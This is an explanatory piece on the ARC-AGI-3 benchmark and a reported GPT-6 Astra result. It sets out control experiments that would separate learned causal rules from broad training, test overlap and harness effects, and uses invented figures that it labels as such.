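ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly an agent can learn an environment it has never seen. The environments are small turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. It scores better if it needs few actions compared with humans. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people can solve all the games. The version revised in April gives 0.50% as the best score by a leading AI model at release.

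The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another harness that used features designed by OpenAI. A harness is the software that passes observations from the game to the model, carries out the model's actions and determines how much of the history the model can still see.

The result is strong evidence that an AI system can learn unfamiliar games quickly. Of the three claims distinguished in the London map example, it supports the one that the agent can learn new models. It does not isolate the transfer of a model learned elsewhere, because the test does not specify an old environment to transfer from. Astra may have brought ideas from thousands of other games, such as the idea that keys open doors, or it may be good at working out rules from a few observations. The benchmark also scores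 only actions, so an agent can do well with a model that covers just the parts of the game it needs.

An experimenter could test for transfer within a single game, since each game has several levels. One copy of the agent would start at a late level, and another would play the earlier levels first. If the second copy needs fewer actions at the late level, it has carried something over. Changing one rule between levels would then show whether it can revise what it carried over.

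Astra's parameters were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%. The higher-scoring harness used OpenAI's own features for managing the context, the part of the history that the model can use. An agent that learns a game's rules in context will lose them if the harness removes the relevant observations. The 62.7% score therefore probably understates how well Astra can infer rules, while the 99.9% score measures Astra and its memory system together.

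The 62.7% score is the right one to compare with the 0.50% from March, because the standard harness tests models from every company in the same way. Even this comparison does not show what caused the rise. Between March and September, developers could have improved their models' general reasoning or trained them on similar games. Keeping the test games private prevents models from memorising them, but models can still become familiar with the genre.

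### Explanations and the experiments that would separate them

A system that does well in a new environment may have learned causal relationships that still hold there. It may also have benefited from broad training, from having already seen the test or a similar one, or from the software around it. Testing each explanation requires a different control.

| Explanation | Control experiment | Result that would support it |
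|---|---|---|
| Shared causes | Train copies in environments that look alike but differ in whether they share a rule with the test | The gain appears only when they share the rule |
| Broad training data | Replace training in the old environment with the same amount of varied practice elsewhere | The gain remains |
| Overlap with the test | Write new environments after training ends, or make familiar objects behave differently | The gain shrinks sharply |
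| Outside scaffolding | Run each model with each harness or planner | The score depends mainly on the harness or planner |

Existing studies include parts of these experiments. PaW's mismatched observations come closest to testing for shared causes, but Lu and colleagues used them only in environments where the agents had trained. Mars makes familiar names misleading, so an agent gets less help from having read about the original game. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores and RoleWorld's hand-designed planner both show large effects of scaffolding. Qwen-AgentWorld takes its training data and test questions from separate sources, which reduces direct overlap but does not control for what the base model had already read.

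Some controls change how familiar objects behave. An agent that does worse on them may have memorised the original environment, or it may have learned a correct rule that no longer applies. Newly written environments avoid this ambiguity if they keep the old rules and change only the details that an agent could have memorised.

A single experiment could separate several explanations. Suppose five copies of the same language model prepare in different ways for a test in the room with the button moved to A1. All five use the same harness, and the experimenter records how often each reaches the food within 20 steps.

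| Preparation | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Logs from unrelated games | 30% |
| Logs from the old room, with actions and observations mismatched | 32% |
| Correct logs from a similar room where the door runs on a clock | 38% |
| Correct logs from the old room | 70% |

With these invented figures, practice with any logs adds 10 points, familiar words add 2, and correct information about the walls and movement adds 6. The remaining 32 points come from having seen a button control the door, even though the button has moved. If the copy trained in the room with the clock had also reached 70%, the rule about the button would have contributed nothing, and the agent would have succeeded because it knew its way around the room.
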